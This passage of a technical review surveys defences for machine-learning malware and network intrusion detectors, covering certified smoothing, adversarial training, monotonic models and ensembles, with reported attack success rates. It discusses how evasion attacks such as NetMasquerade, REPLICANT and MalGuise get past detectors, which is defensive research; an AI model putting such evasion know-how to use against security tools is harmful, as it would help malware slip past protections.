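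The guarantee works because the noisy copies of two similar flows overlap heavily. If most copies of the original are classified as malicious, a small change to the flow cannot alter the classification of enough copies to reverse the vote. This holds for any attack algorithm because the argument covers every change of that size.

For example, suppose σ is 0.25 and the model classifies 190 of 200 noisy copies as malicious. The observed share is 95%, but the true probability might be lower, because 200 copies are only a sample. Smoothing therefore uses a cautious estimate. With 99.9% confidence, p is at least 88.4%, for which Φ⁻¹ is about 1.19. The certified radius is

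$$R = 0.25 \times 1.19 \approx 0.30.$$

An attacker could change one feature by 0.30, or nine features by 0.10 each, without changing the decision. If all 200 copies had agreed, the cautious estimate would be 96.6% and the radius 0.46, the largest possible with this noise level and number of copies. If the estimate is 50% or less, the classifier abstains, meaning it gives no certified answer.

More noise allows a larger radius but makes flows harder to classify. The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the smoothed model classifies correctly with at least the required radius.

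Li tested smoothing on intrusion detectors that turn flow features into text for a large language model. Without training on noisy flows, certified accuracy was 14–33% in three of four tests and 57% in the other. Adding noisy flows to the training data raised certified accuracy to 68–100% on two of three datasets. On the third, it stayed at 24% or below until Li doubled the number of noisy training copies, which raised it to 76% for one model and 69% for another.

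Li added noise only to features that the sender of the traffic controls directly. Adding noise to the other features made the detectors abstain on up to 68% of flows and did not help against an attacker who could not set those features.

### BARS and its limit

Ordinary smoothing adds the same amount of noise to every feature. Traffic features measure different things, such as durations and packet counts, so one noise level doesn't suit them all. *BARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that learns how much noise to add to each feature, which allows it to certify a larger region.

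BARS was tested on Kitsune, on a system that looks for new classes of traffic, and on one that sorts malicious traffic into known classes. It gave stronger guarantees than the earlier methods on all three, and took 99% less time on average than exact methods.

These guarantees cover only changes in features. Liu and colleagues added BARS to Whisper and the recurrent neural network and ran NetMasquerade against them on eight datasets, and BARS failed to stop the attack. The attack's changes to the traffic moved the features beyond the certified limits, so the result does not disprove the mathematics of BARS.

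A small change to traffic can easily do this. Suppose a flow has four packets of 1,000 bytes each, and someone adds one of 100 bytes. The smallest packet size falls from 1,000 bytes to 100, the average falls to 820, and the standard deviation rises from 0 to 360. If the detector divides sizes by 1,500 to scale them to between 0 and 1, the smallest size alone moves by 0.6, which is twice the radius in the earlier example.

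On some datasets, NetMasquerade succeeded more often against detectors defended by BARS than against undefended ones. Liu and colleagues think the noise BARS adds made the detectors less accurate, even though the detectors had been trained on noisy data. A certified defence can therefore make a detector easier to evade if the attacker can exceed the certified limit.

Li's more recent method still has part of this problem. On one dataset, its guarantee covers changes to 14 features that the sender sets directly, but only if the timing averages for the whole flow stay fixed. Adding or delaying packets would usually change those averages too.

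### CertTA

CertTA sets its limits in terms of two kinds of traffic change that Yan and colleagues describe. Additive changes lengthen or delay packets, increasing existing values. Discrete changes insert packets. The standard formula does not handle insertion well because it measures the distance between lists of equal length, and an inserted packet makes the list longer.

CertTA therefore generates random copies that reflect both kinds of change, and derives a single certified region that covers both. An operator can compare this region directly with the changes an attacker might make to the traffic. Liu and colleagues recommended this kind of guarantee after testing BARS.

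Yan and colleagues tested CertTA with six models, two public datasets and three earlier attacks that combine several kinds of change. The models included two transformers and versions of Kitsune and Whisper that learned from labelled traffic, unlike the original Kitsune. CertTA provided much stronger guarantees than BARS, ordinary randomised smoothing and a third certification method, and the researchers describe its loss of performance on clean traffic as very small.

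The guarantee does not cover changes outside the certified region, which an attacker can still make, so Yan and colleagues add an anomaly detector. The certified classifier should still recognise a flow that the attacker changes only slightly, and a heavily changed flow should look unusual enough for the anomaly detector to flag. They report that the combined system had a consistently high defence rate across the attack strengths they tested.

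This combination relies on large changes looking unusual. NetMasquerade imitates benign traffic, and it evaded both Kitsune and Whisper, two of the three anomaly detectors that Yan and colleagues used. Neither study tested NetMasquerade against CertTA, although Zhuotao Liu and Ke Xu worked on both. Liu and colleagues tested it against BARS instead. An attack outside the certified region that still looked ordinary would get past both parts. The anomaly detector would also add its own false alarms.

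Smoothing also adds computation to every decision, whereas PANTS adds it during training. The CertTA team estimates that repeating all its experiments could take several weeks on a server like the one it used, which had three powerful graphics processors. That estimate covers many models and attacks, so it doesn't show how much computation one detector needs. Li's procedure gives a better idea of the daily load, because it classifies 220 noisy copies of every flow. On a network with 340 flows a second, that would mean about 75,000 classifications a second. The detector can classify the copies in parallel, but the operator of a busy network might prefer to certify only a sample of the traffic.

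### Does a certificate say more than an attack?

Jin and Apostolaki argued against certification for two reasons. The first is that methods like BARS define their limits over features, so they cannot represent what an attacker can do to packets. The second is that adversarially trained models do better against actual attacks than certificates can prove, and performance against actual attacks is the better guide to real risk.

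CertTA largely answers the first objection. The second concerns what the two measurements mean. Suppose a detector faces 100 malicious flows, and the attacker can change them only in certain ways. If certificates guarantee detection of 60 flows, and the detector still catches 85 under the strongest known attack, the worst possible attack would leave between 60 and 85 detected. The true number may be above 60 because the method can fail to certify flows that the detector would catch despite any allowed change, and it may be below 85 because someone may invent a better attack.

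The PANTS results show how large the second error can be. An operator who tested the classifiers only with the reinforcement-learning attack would have found a median success rate of 19.57%, whereas PANTS reached 35.31%. PANTS is a better test, but there is no reason to think it is the strongest possible attack.

The two figures can also be close. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) reports an exact check of two intrusion detectors built from decision trees. A solver looked for any change within a fixed limit that would let a malicious flow escape detection, and certified the flow if it proved that none existed. At the smaller of two limits, it certified at least 99.8% of flows for a random forest and 100.0%, after rounding, for XGBoost, which adds up the scores of many trees. Under attack searches with the same limit, both models still detected about 99.7% of flows.

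PANTS also uses a solver, but when the solver finds no flow, that rules out only the feature values it was given. Other values might still fool the model, so the result is not a certificate. The exact check of the tree models covered every permitted change, while keeping whole numbers whole and each minimum no greater than the mean. However, it still set its limit over features and did not construct packets, so Jin and Apostolaki's first objection applies to it.

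Cullen and colleagues criticise certificates for a different reason. A certificate guarantees that small changes to the input will not alter the model's answer, but it doesn't show that the answer is right. A detector that labelled everything benign would have certificates of unlimited size but catch no attacks. Similarly, if an attacker has already disguised a malicious flow well enough, smoothing may certify it as benign.

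An operator therefore cannot use a certificate to decide whether an incoming flow is safe. Certified accuracy avoids part of this problem because researchers measure it on labelled test traffic, where they know which answers are correct. Cullen and colleagues also warn that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where evasion is impossible and can search elsewhere. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

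Their argument does not favour empirical hardening either. They say most such defences respond to particular attacks, so an attacker can defeat the defence by finding one method the defender overlooked. PANTS did better than this description suggests in the test with 16 attackers, but attacks still succeeded against the hardened models.

The measured success rate is more useful to an operator worried about today's attacks, provided the tests include strong attacks on the finished model. A certificate is more useful against attacks that nobody has invented yet, but only if its limit covers the changes an attacker can make to real traffic. The PANTS and CertTA papers do not compare the two defences, and although both papers use the same reinforcement-learning attack, they use it on different datasets. A developer could apply both defences to one model, hardening it before smoothing it. Li's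 detectors needed special training before their certificates were useful, but neither paper tests whether training with PANTS would have the same effect.

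## Fifteen rounds of attack and retraining on Android detectors

McFadden and colleagues also used REPLICANT, their attack on Android malware detectors, as a training method. Like Jin and Apostolaki with PANTS, they trained each model on changes that a real attacker could make and repeated the process as the model improved. They then tested the hardened detectors against a different attacker, against attackers with new options, and on three years of new malware, which little earlier work had done. Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) wrote in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* that the value of adversarial training for real malware detection was poorly understood, partly because each study had examined different variables.

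### How the rounds work

Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) introduced the fifteen-round scheme in *How to Train your Antivirus*. They applied it to a commercial antivirus's neural network, which classifies Windows programs from reports of their behaviour on an isolated test machine. Before retraining, an attacker who could make up to 1,000 changes to each report evaded the network 73.8% of the time. After fifteen rounds, the attacker never succeeded, and accuracy on unaltered reports was still about 99%. Standard adversarial training, which ignored the limits on how an attacker can change a program, left the attacker's success rate at 72.2%.

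The malware came from only three families, so the network had an easier task than a working antivirus. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also stressed that the protection applies to a defined set of attacker abilities, and that hardening a model against one attack can weaken it against others. One training run took about 45 hours because they edited the reports directly, and they estimated that altering and running the programs themselves would have taken about seven years.

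McFadden and colleagues began each round by training a new attacker, a white-box version of REPLICANT, against the current detector. The attacker could see the detector's scores and make unlimited attempts. Defenders have that access to their own models, and a weaker attacker might have failed only because it lacked information. The researchers collected every distinct adversarial example the attacker produced during training, labelled them "malicious", added them to the detector's training data, and retrained the detector.

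In a trial of the method, the first round produced about 16,200 new examples and the fifth about 1,700. McFadden and colleagues doubled the length of the attacker's training after every fifth round, and the number of new examples rose from 541 in round 10 to 3,444 in round 11. When they kept the training short throughout, round 11 produced only 88. Training the attacker too briefly can therefore make a detector look safer than it is. By round 15, even the longer training produced only 221.

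### Varied examples and greedy ones

For comparison, the researchers hardened the same detectors with the greedy attack that Pierazzi and colleagues had used on DREBIN. At each step, the attack makes the change that lowers the detector's score most. It always makes the same changes when given the same app and detector.

An example shows why this training is narrow. Suppose an attacker can choose from 100 permitted changes, and any three of them are enough to hide a malicious app. The greedy attacker picks the three strongest. Retraining teaches the detector to disregard those three, and in the next round the attacker picks the three strongest that remain. After fifteen rounds the detector has learned to disregard 45 changes, but an attacker can still evade it with any three of the other 55. REPLICANT chooses changes partly at random while it learns, and the defender keeps examples from the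 whole learning process, so the detector trains on many more of the 100 changes and many combinations of them.

The table shows how often each attacker evaded the hardened detectors. All seven used the same 10,000 features. The malicious apps date from the two years after the training data, and the rates cover only those that every detector caught without an attack.

| Detector | Hardened with REPLICANT, attacked by REPLICANT | Hardened with REPLICANT, attacked by greedy | Hardened with greedy, attacked by REPLICANT | Hardened with greedy, attacked by greedy |
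|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (SVM) | 9.8% | 10.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| SecSVM, an SVM designed to resist evasion | 8.9% | 9.3% | 48.4% | 49.3% |
| Random forest | 1.9% | 3.7% | 77.4% | 7.8% |
| DeepDrebin, a plain neural network | 7.2% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 13.6% |
| RAMDA, a neural network that first compresses the features | 16.0% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 19.6% |
| HCC, a neural network that learns which apps are similar | 18.2% | 51.2% | 25.7% | 46.6% |
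| DRMD, trained by reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 8.8% | 86.4% | 12.2% |
| Mean | 9.9% | 16.3% | 62.4% | 35.6% |

The random forest and DRMD fit the explanation best. Greedy training protected them well against the greedy attacker, but REPLICANT still evaded them about 80% of the time. DRMD had been the hardest detector to evade with attacks built on other models, but that resistance gave it little protection against an attacker with full knowledge of it.

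Unusual results for two detectors raise some of the means. Greedy training did not make the ordinary SVM more robust, even against the greedy attacker, and including this detector raises the last column's mean from about 25% to 35.6%. HCC stayed vulnerable to the greedy attacker whichever way the researchers hardened it. Without HCC, the greedy attacker's mean success against detectors hardened with REPLICANT would be 10.5%, about the same as REPLICANT's.

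McFadden and colleagues credit the wider protection to the variety of the examples. Their results support this, but they report no test in which both methods supplied the same number of examples, so quantity may also have helped. The greedy attacker was also only a partial test of how the detectors hardened with REPLICANT handle unfamiliar attacks, because it had the same changes available as REPLICANT and differed only in how it chose among them.

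### The cost in ordinary accuracy

McFadden and colleagues measured the cost of hardening with the F1 score, which is calculated from precision P and the detection rate R:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 is high only if precision and the detection rate are both high. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, and a detector catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 19 benign apps, its precision is 80/99, or 80.8%, its detection rate is 80%, and its F1 is 80.4%.

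That was also the seven detectors' mean F1 in the first month after training, before any hardening. Hardening with REPLICANT lowered it to 74.8%, and greedy training to 77.3%. F1 doesn't show which kind of error increased. In the example, it would fall to about 74.8% if the detector wrongly flagged 34 benign apps instead of 19, or if it caught 71 malicious apps instead of 80.

Extra false alarms could also explain some of the robustness, because a detector that flags more apps of every kind is harder to evade. They can't explain all of it, because a detector that flagged every app would be impossible to evade but would have an F1 of only 18% when a tenth of the apps are malicious.

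The loss in score varied greatly between detectors. SecSVM fell from 78.7% to 60.8%, and DRMD from 76.8% to 65.9%. The random forest lost only 1.5 points, although it ended up the hardest to evade, and DeepDrebin's score rose slightly. A developer who can choose the type of model may therefore be able to avoid most of the loss.

### When the attacker gains new options

In the tests so far, the defender had trained on every change the attacker could make. To see what happens otherwise, McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors again with only half of the permitted changes. When the attackers were limited to the same half, the results were similar to before. REPLICANT evaded the detectors hardened with it 8.7% of the time, and the greedy attacker 14.6%.

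The researchers then gave the attackers the other half in five steps, without retraining the detectors. With the full set, REPLICANT succeeded 91.3% of the time against the detectors trained on varied examples. Its success rate against the detectors hardened with the greedy attack rose from 49.5% to 96.1%. Training on varied examples protected better at every step, but its advantage shrank from about 41 percentage points to about five.

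In the example with 100 changes, this defender has trained the detector on only 50 of them, no matter how many ways those 50 were combined. The detector was not trained to ignore the other 50, which lie outside the set S in the min-max formula for adversarial training.

The PANTS experiments gave a more hopeful result, since a traffic classifier hardened against one attacker also resisted another with an ability it had not seen in training. The features may explain the difference. Delaying, resizing or adding packets all affect the same few measurements of timing and size, so training against one change can help against another. An Android detector has thousands of yes-or-no features, and each permitted change affects only a few of them, so learning to disregard one change may help very little against the next.

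The test was harsh because the attacker's options doubled while the defender learned nothing, and because the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. A black-box attacker with the same new options might succeed less often. But the new changes came from the same collection as the old ones. A new technique could differ from them much more, and so could succeed more than 91.3% of the time.

### Three years of updates

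Detectors also have to keep up with new apps, and people can label only a few of them. *DRMD* (2025), which introduced the detector of that name, cites estimates that up to 10,000 apps a day reach the Google Play store, while an average company can review about 80 samples a day by hand. In active learning, analysts label the apps that the detector classifies with the least confidence, where labels are most useful, and the detector then trains on them.

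McFadden and colleagues simulated active learning with 400 labelled apps a month. They compared five versions of the detectors on up to three years of new apps. The F1 column is roughly the average of the monthly scores.

| Version of the detectors | F1 over time | White-box attack success | Black-box attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated or hardened | 26.7% | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Updated monthly | 49.8% | 98.2% | 88.5% |
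| Hardened once, never updated | 29.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardened once, then updated monthly | 47.9% | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Updated monthly with fresh attacked samples as well | 49.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Ordinary updates recovered much of the lost accuracy but gave almost no protection against attacks. Hardening alone protected the detectors against attacks but recovered little of the accuracy. Its small gain in F1 over time may have come from the adversarial examples, which gave the detectors more malware variants to learn from.

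Ordinary monthly updates also weakened a hardened detector's protection, raising white-box attack success from 0.1% to 19.4%. The updates contained no attacked samples, so they did nothing to preserve what the detector had learned about attacks. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) addresses the related problem of making a deployed model robust to a newly discovered attack without losing its robustness to older ones.

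*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) also studied Android malware over time but updated its detectors differently, by retraining them on a growing collection of apps. This reduced the loss of robustness but did not prevent it. The study altered feature values rather than the apps themselves, and it transferred its attacks from other models.

The last version in the table, which McFadden and colleagues call robust active learning, kept both kinds of protection. Each month they ran one round of REPLICANT training on the newly collected malware and added the resulting examples to the update. F1 was within a point of the score from ordinary updating, and attack success stayed below 1%. But the average F1 was 49%, far below the 80% the detectors had reached in their first month, so most of the damage from concept drift remained.

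The 0.6% is also much less reassuring than it looks, because the attackers in this test never adapted. They kept using strategies from the detectors' original training period, while the detectors changed every month. The earlier results suggest that this matters a lot. After McFadden and colleagues had hardened detectors once, these fixed attackers evaded them only 0.1% of the time, but white-box attackers in the fifteen-round experiment still evaded hardened detectors between 9.9% and 16.3% of the time. The difference in test periods is unlikely to explain a hundredfold gap.

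*More Is Never Less* tested detectors against a white-box greedy attacker that adapted to each monthly update, choosing its changes against the newly updated detector. The attacker could make up to 100 changes to each app. Of 11 established detectors with ordinary monthly updates, it evaded ten at least 95.7% of the time and the other, RAMDA, 64.4% of the time.

The researchers then disguised all the new malware every month and let the disguised apps enter the pool from which analysts chose 400 to label. This reduced the attacker's success against DRMD from 100% to 26.0%, and against DeepDrebin to 55.4%, but the attacker still evaded the original DREBIN detector every time. DRMD's F1 also fell, from 43.6% without attacks to 32.3%.

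These detectors were trained on far fewer attacked samples than robust active learning would have used, and they had not gone through fifteen rounds of hardening first. Robust active learning might therefore do better than 26.0% against an attacker who adapts, but nobody has shown that it would stay near 0.6%.

Attackers could also exploit regular updates. *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023) warns that attackers could submit apps designed to be chosen for labelling. Even if analysts label them correctly, training on these apps could gradually move the decision boundary so that the detector misses other malware.

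### Defending without a complete list

A defender who cannot list every technique attackers might use has to harden the detector again whenever a new one comes to light. Until then, the detector may have little protection against that technique. Alternatively, the defender can build a model that no change of a certain kind can fool, which requires knowing the kind of change without having to list every example.

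Many attacks on malware detectors only add material to a program, because removing code might break it. Monotonic models, whose scores cannot fall when a feature is added, resist all such attacks. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) describes robust detectors in general as a preprocessing step followed by a monotonic function.

*More Is Never Less* applies this idea to Android in a detector called MalSets. It converts each feature of an app into a list of numbers. For each position in the lists, it keeps only the largest number found in any of the app's features, then multiplies these maximums by weights that are never negative and adds them up. If S is the app's original set of features and o is whatever the attacker adds, the score f always satisfies

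$$f(S \cup o) \ge f(S).$$

For example, suppose a malicious app's maximums are 0.9 and 0.2, and the weights are 2 and 1. The score is 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.0. The attacker adds a harmless-looking feature whose numbers are 0.1 and 0.4. The first maximum stays at 0.9 and the second rises to 0.4, so the score becomes 2.2. No added feature can lower the score, even if the attacker knows every weight.

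None of the five attacks in the study ever evaded MalSets. An otherwise identical detector without MalSets's limit on weights had a higher F1 when not under attack (48.1% against 38.4%), but the white-box greedy attacker evaded it 96.5% of the time. When the researchers disguised all the malware and let it enter the monthly updates, the unrestricted detector's F1 fell to 36.7%, or to 30.3% if the attacker also tried to keep the disguised apps from being chosen for labelling. MalSets stayed at 38.4%. The better choice depends on how much of the malware a defender expects to be disguised. If little of it is, the unrestricted detector would catch more malware or raise fewer false alarms.

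As with other monotonic models, much of the loss in accuracy comes from not using benign traits as evidence. If a benign app has every feature of a malicious one and more, the detector must score the benign app at least as high, so it cannot flag the malware without also flagging the benign app. This problem affected 32% of the malware when detectors used only 10,000 features. MalSets reduces the share to 3% by using every feature the software extracts from an app, including ones that first appeared after training.

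The guarantee covers any number and kind of added features, so it would have held in the test where REPLICANT's options doubled, provided the new changes also only added features. It does not cover an attacker who removes or hides the features that make an app look malicious. The researchers leave that problem open, along with poisoning by an attacker who adds malicious-looking features to benign apps.

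## Windows malware detectors retrained every month

On Android, McFadden and colleagues kept detectors both current and hard to evade by adding adversarial samples to every monthly update. Windows detectors need the same updates, but their adversarial samples take much longer to make, because altering a compiled program without breaking it can require hours of computing. Researchers therefore first had to find out whether adversarial training on real Windows programs was feasible.

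### Adversarial training on raw programs

In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (2023), Lucas, Pai and colleagues worked mainly with MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes instead of features chosen by engineers. Their dataset was 278,316 Windows programs that first appeared in 2020. Without hardening, MalConv caught 96% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

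The detector was trained to resist three white-box attacks, Disp, IPR and Kreuk, which alter a program without changing what it does. The test used 100 malicious files that the original model had detected with high confidence. Training on each attack separately cut that attack's success rate from 90% to 5% for Disp, from 26% to 6% for IPR and from 84% to 30% for Kreuk. The hardened models still caught 90% to 95% of ordinary malware.

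The main obstacle was computing time. At the speed of earlier work, generating the IPR examples for one pass through the training data would have taken about 31 years. Lucas and colleagues sped up the code, stopped each attack early, and ran more than 140 processes in parallel on 13 servers. One pass then took one to ten days.

Stopping the training attacks early did little harm to the defence. A model trained on Disp attacks of at most ten rounds cut the success rate of 200-round attacks to about 9%. Training on small changes also protected against changes up to five times larger. After training on the largest Kreuk changes, however, the model caught only 17% of ordinary malware at the same FPR, and the attacks succeeded more often than before.

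A year later, Lucas, Lin and colleagues published a follow-up, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*. They estimated that the 2023 method needed between 12 and 463 days of processor time per model. Their faster method, GreedyBlock, trains on altered files without requiring that they still run, which removes the slowest step. The table compares the most robust model from each kind of training. For Disp and Kreuk, the success rates are averages over three limits on the size of the change.

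| Trained on | Disp success | IPR success | Kreuk success | Ordinary malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 90% | 26% | 84% | 96% |
| Disp | 8% | 13% | 54% | 93% |
| IPR | 74% | 7% | 86% | 96% |
| Kreuk | 65% | 19% | 35% | 87% |
| All three | 14% | 13% | 21% | 91% |
| GreedyBlock | 10% | 10% | 13% | 96% |

Training a detector on one attack sometimes protected it against others. Training on Disp halved the success of IPR and also weakened Kreuk, but training on IPR gave no protection against Kreuk. Training on all three attacks protected the detector fairly well against each.

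Training on GreedyBlock did better still and took about 11 days of processor time, compared with 173 for training on all three attacks. But Lucas and colleagues picked this model from 375 candidates by its results on the same 100 files, so part of its lead may be luck. GreedyBlock's files were not valid programs, yet they worked well for training, whereas in PANTS unrealistic examples made poor training material for traffic classifiers. The difference may be that the researchers designed GreedyBlock's changes to resemble those of Disp and Kreuk, which may matter more than whether the file runs.

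### How AdvDA aligns old and new malware

All the programs in those tests came from a single year, so the results give little evidence of how well the protection would work as malware changed. *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection* (Li, Iyengar and colleagues, 2024) covers that change but not attacks on the model. Its detector, now known as AdvDA (adversarial domain adaptation), is designed for an operator who has plenty of labelled old malware but can label only a few new files each month. "Adversarial" here means that two parts of the model are trained against each other, not that there is an attacker.

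Ordinary retraining works poorly with so few labels. A model trained from scratch sees too little new malware, and a model that continues from its earlier training may keep relying on patterns that have disappeared. For example, if much of the old malware had been compressed with the same tool, a model could learn to recognise traces of the tool. It would then miss new malware without those traces and might flag harmless programs that had them.

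AdvDA consists of three neural networks. A generator turns each file into a list of numbers, a classifier uses the list to decide whether the file is malicious, and a discriminator uses the same list to guess whether the file is old or new. Training adjusts the generator and classifier to minimise

$$L_{\text{old}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{new}} + \lambda_2\,\Omega.$$

The first two terms are the classification losses on old files and on the few labelled new ones. The third, Ω, measures how well the discriminator can tell the two periods apart, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the last two terms. If the discriminator is certain and always right, Ω is 0. If it gives every file a 50% chance of being old, Ω is 2 ln 0.5, or about −1.39.

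The generator can therefore lower the total by leaving out whatever distinguishes old files from new ones, such as traces of the compression tool. It can't leave out everything, because the classifier would then make more mistakes and the first two terms would rise. The remaining traits should be ones that identify malware in both periods.

On malware from 2024, AdvDA with 200 labelled files a month was as accurate as other models trained on three-quarters of the month's malware, more than 1,000 files. Continuing to train an existing model took 500 labels to match this. Accuracy was only 77% to 79% in all three cases, so the task remained hard even with plenty of labels.

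### The monthly test

In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested whether AdvDA could also withstand attacks. The old malware came from March to May 2024. Each month from July to November, they trained the detector on the old files and 500 labelled files from that month, both malicious and benign, then tested it on the next month's malware. They discarded each month's 500 files before the next update.

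Each month, between 27% and 50% of the malware families had not appeared in the previous month, and in the five test months the range was 35% to 50%. Some of these families may have appeared in earlier months, so they may not all have been new to the detector. The benign files had no dates, so the test leaves out changes in ordinary software, which could cause more false alarms.

The version of AdvDA in this test converts each program into an image and classifies the image. One attacker used PGD, the standard white-box method, to change every pixel by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels in a weak attack and up to 8 in a strong one. The other used MalGuise, a black-box attack that alters real programs and relies only on the detector's score.

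*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the MalGuise attack and reported success rates mostly above 95% against three research detectors. Against five antivirus products, the attack succeeded up to 74.97% of the time. More than 91% of the altered files kept their original function.

Li and colleagues hardened AdvDA by training it further on attacked files. They attacked only the new files in some versions and both new and old files in others. They then ran a new PGD attack on every finished model, using four times as many steps as in training.

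Attack success is the share of malicious files that evaded detection, out of those that all nine models in the study had caught before the attack. The table averages results over five months and three thresholds, which correspond to FPRs of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. It leaves out the models trained on strong PGD and one other variant.

| Training | Weak PGD success | Strong PGD success | MalGuise success | Ordinary malware caught | Hours per update |
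|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| Weak PGD, new files only | 28.6% | 99.9% | 15.0% | 68.4% | 0.71 |
| Weak PGD, old and new files | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise, new malware only | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise, old and new malware | 100% | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Even the undefended detector missed about 30% of ordinary malware. MalConv had missed only 4% at a much stricter threshold, but the data was easier because Lucas and colleagues kept only malware that at least 40 antivirus products had flagged.

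### Stronger attacks and different attacks

Training on weak PGD protected well against weak PGD but poorly against the strong version, which still succeeded 75.9% of the time against the better of the two models in the table. Training on strong PGD reduced that to 12.1%, but the detector then caught only 57.5% of ordinary malware. A defender who trains against the stronger attack therefore misses more ordinary malware, whether or not the attack comes.

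In the 2023 results, by contrast, training on small changes helped against larger ones. The difference may be due to what the attacks' limits control. Raising the limit for Disp or Kreuk lets the attacker alter more of the file in much the same way, whereas strong PGD can change every pixel by up to four times the maximum in the weak training examples.

Training on either PGD or MalGuise did not protect models against the other attack. Both models trained on MalGuise failed against every PGD attack, as the undefended model had. Against the six models trained on PGD, MalGuise succeeded between 10.2% and 15.0% of the time, compared with 12.9% against the undefended model. The rates varied so much from month to month that these differences mean little.

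Li and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on both the model and the threat. Calling a detector "robust" is therefore incomplete unless the attack is specified. They advise operators to choose a defence for the attack they expect, although operators often will not know which attack to expect.

PGD and MalGuise differ greatly, however. PGD slightly changes the whole image, while MalGuise changes a few places in the program. The attacks in the 2023 study were more alike, and some protection did carry over between them. Training on several attacks at once also worked in that study, but Li and colleagues did not try training one model on both PGD and MalGuise.

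PGD fooled the undefended detector every time, but it altered only the image, so this result does not show that an attacker could hide real malware this way. MalGuise had to produce a program, so its 13% figure is more relevant to an operator.

### When the defence costs more than the attack

Attacking the old files during training helped much more against PGD than against MalGuise. It cut the success rate of the weak version of PGD from 28.6% to 3.2%, and that of MalGuise from 5.1% to 3.2%. Li and colleagues suggest that PGD changes different files in similar ways, so what the model learns from old files also applies to new ones. MalGuise's changes are specific to each program.

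The defence that produced this small gain against MalGuise also lowered detection of ordinary malware by 32 to 44 percentage points, depending on the threshold. Each update took 76.8 times as long as without a defence, and nearly all the extra time was spent running attacks on the old malware.

A rough calculation shows that the heavy defence was a poor trade-off. If MalGuise succeeded equally often on all the malware a model catches, the undefended detector would catch about 61% of attacked malware (70.3% × 0.871), and the heavily defended one about 30%. The heavy defence would be the better choice only if MalGuise could hide more than about 57% of what the undefended detector catches. Training on attacked new malware alone would leave about 66% detected, with little downside.

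The heavy defence might have failed because it replaced the old malware files with attacked versions. Lucas and colleagues had filled half of every training batch with unaltered files and lost far less detection. None of the MalGuise defences in the 2026 study trained on both the original and attacked versions of the old malware, so the result doesn't rule out a way of using it that loses less detection.

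### How far the 13% and 5% apply

Both MalGuise figures come from small groups of files, because they include only files that all nine models had detected. There were between 54 and 541 such files for each combination of month and threshold. In the smallest group, a single file changes the success rate by almost two percentage points. The weakest model largely determined which files were included, so they were mostly malware that the better models detected with confidence. MalGuise might succeed more often on the excluded files.

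The low success rate against the undefended detector also seems to depend on that detector's design. As a check, Li and colleagues ran MalGuise against MalConv on files from the same test set, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. They attribute AdvDA's resistance to an image network that responds mainly to broad patterns and so tends to be little affected by small local changes.

They tested only this image-based design. In the 2024 comparison, Li and colleagues got their best results from a version of AdvDA that uses a map of the order in which a program's instructions can run. With 20 labelled new files, it reached 96.6% accuracy on an older dataset, against 88.6% for an image-based version. An operator has good reason to prefer the more accurate design, but its resistance to MalGuise is unknown.

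An attacker who searched for longer might also do better. The 2026 study limited how long MalGuise could search for a successful change, on the grounds that a much longer search would be impractical. The reported training times suggest that each attack took only minutes on one processor. The total time is long for a defender who has to attack thousands of files every month, but an attacker with one program to hide could search for much longer.

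For future work, Li and colleagues propose running two detectors side by side, one trained on PGD and the other on MalGuise, and flagging a file if either detects it. An attacker would then have to evade both with the same file. But if each detector had an FPR of 1%, the pair would wrongly flag between 1% and 2% of benign files, and lowering that to 1% would require stricter thresholds, which would miss more malware.

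## Do ensembles help? Fifteen network detectors compared

Li and colleagues propose running two detectors side by side to detect Windows malware, which creates a small ensemble. Ensembles are meant to make attacks harder because the same input has to mislead several models. The added protection depends on how the system combines the models' outputs and how often the models misclassify the same inputs.

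### Three models and a vote

Suppose three models each miss 30% of attacks and the system follows the majority. An attack then evades detection if at least two models miss it. If the models' errors are independent, the probability of this is

$$3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 = 0.189 + 0.027 = 21.6\%.$$

If all three models miss exactly the same attacks, the vote changes nothing and the miss rate stays at 30%.

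A majority vote can also miss more attacks than a single model. If an attacker alters the inputs so that each model misses 80% of them, again independently, the majority misses 89.6%. When errors are independent, voting helps only if each model is right more than half the time.

A stricter rule raises an alarm if any model does. If each model misses 30% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 2.7% of attacks would evade all three. But this rule also raises more false alarms. If each model wrongly flags 1% of benign inputs, the rule flags almost 3% of them, while a majority vote flags about 0.03%.

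The members of an ensemble rarely make independent errors in practice, for the same reasons that attacks transfer between models. Kitsune, an ensemble, had the highest evasion rate in the tests by Han and colleagues.

### TIKI-TAKA's three defences

Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras (2022) reported an early test of ensembles for intrusion detection in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*. Their framework, TIKI-TAKA, used three neural networks: a plain one, a convolutional one, and one that combined convolutional layers with a memory for sequences. They trained all three on a public dataset of 16.8 million flows.

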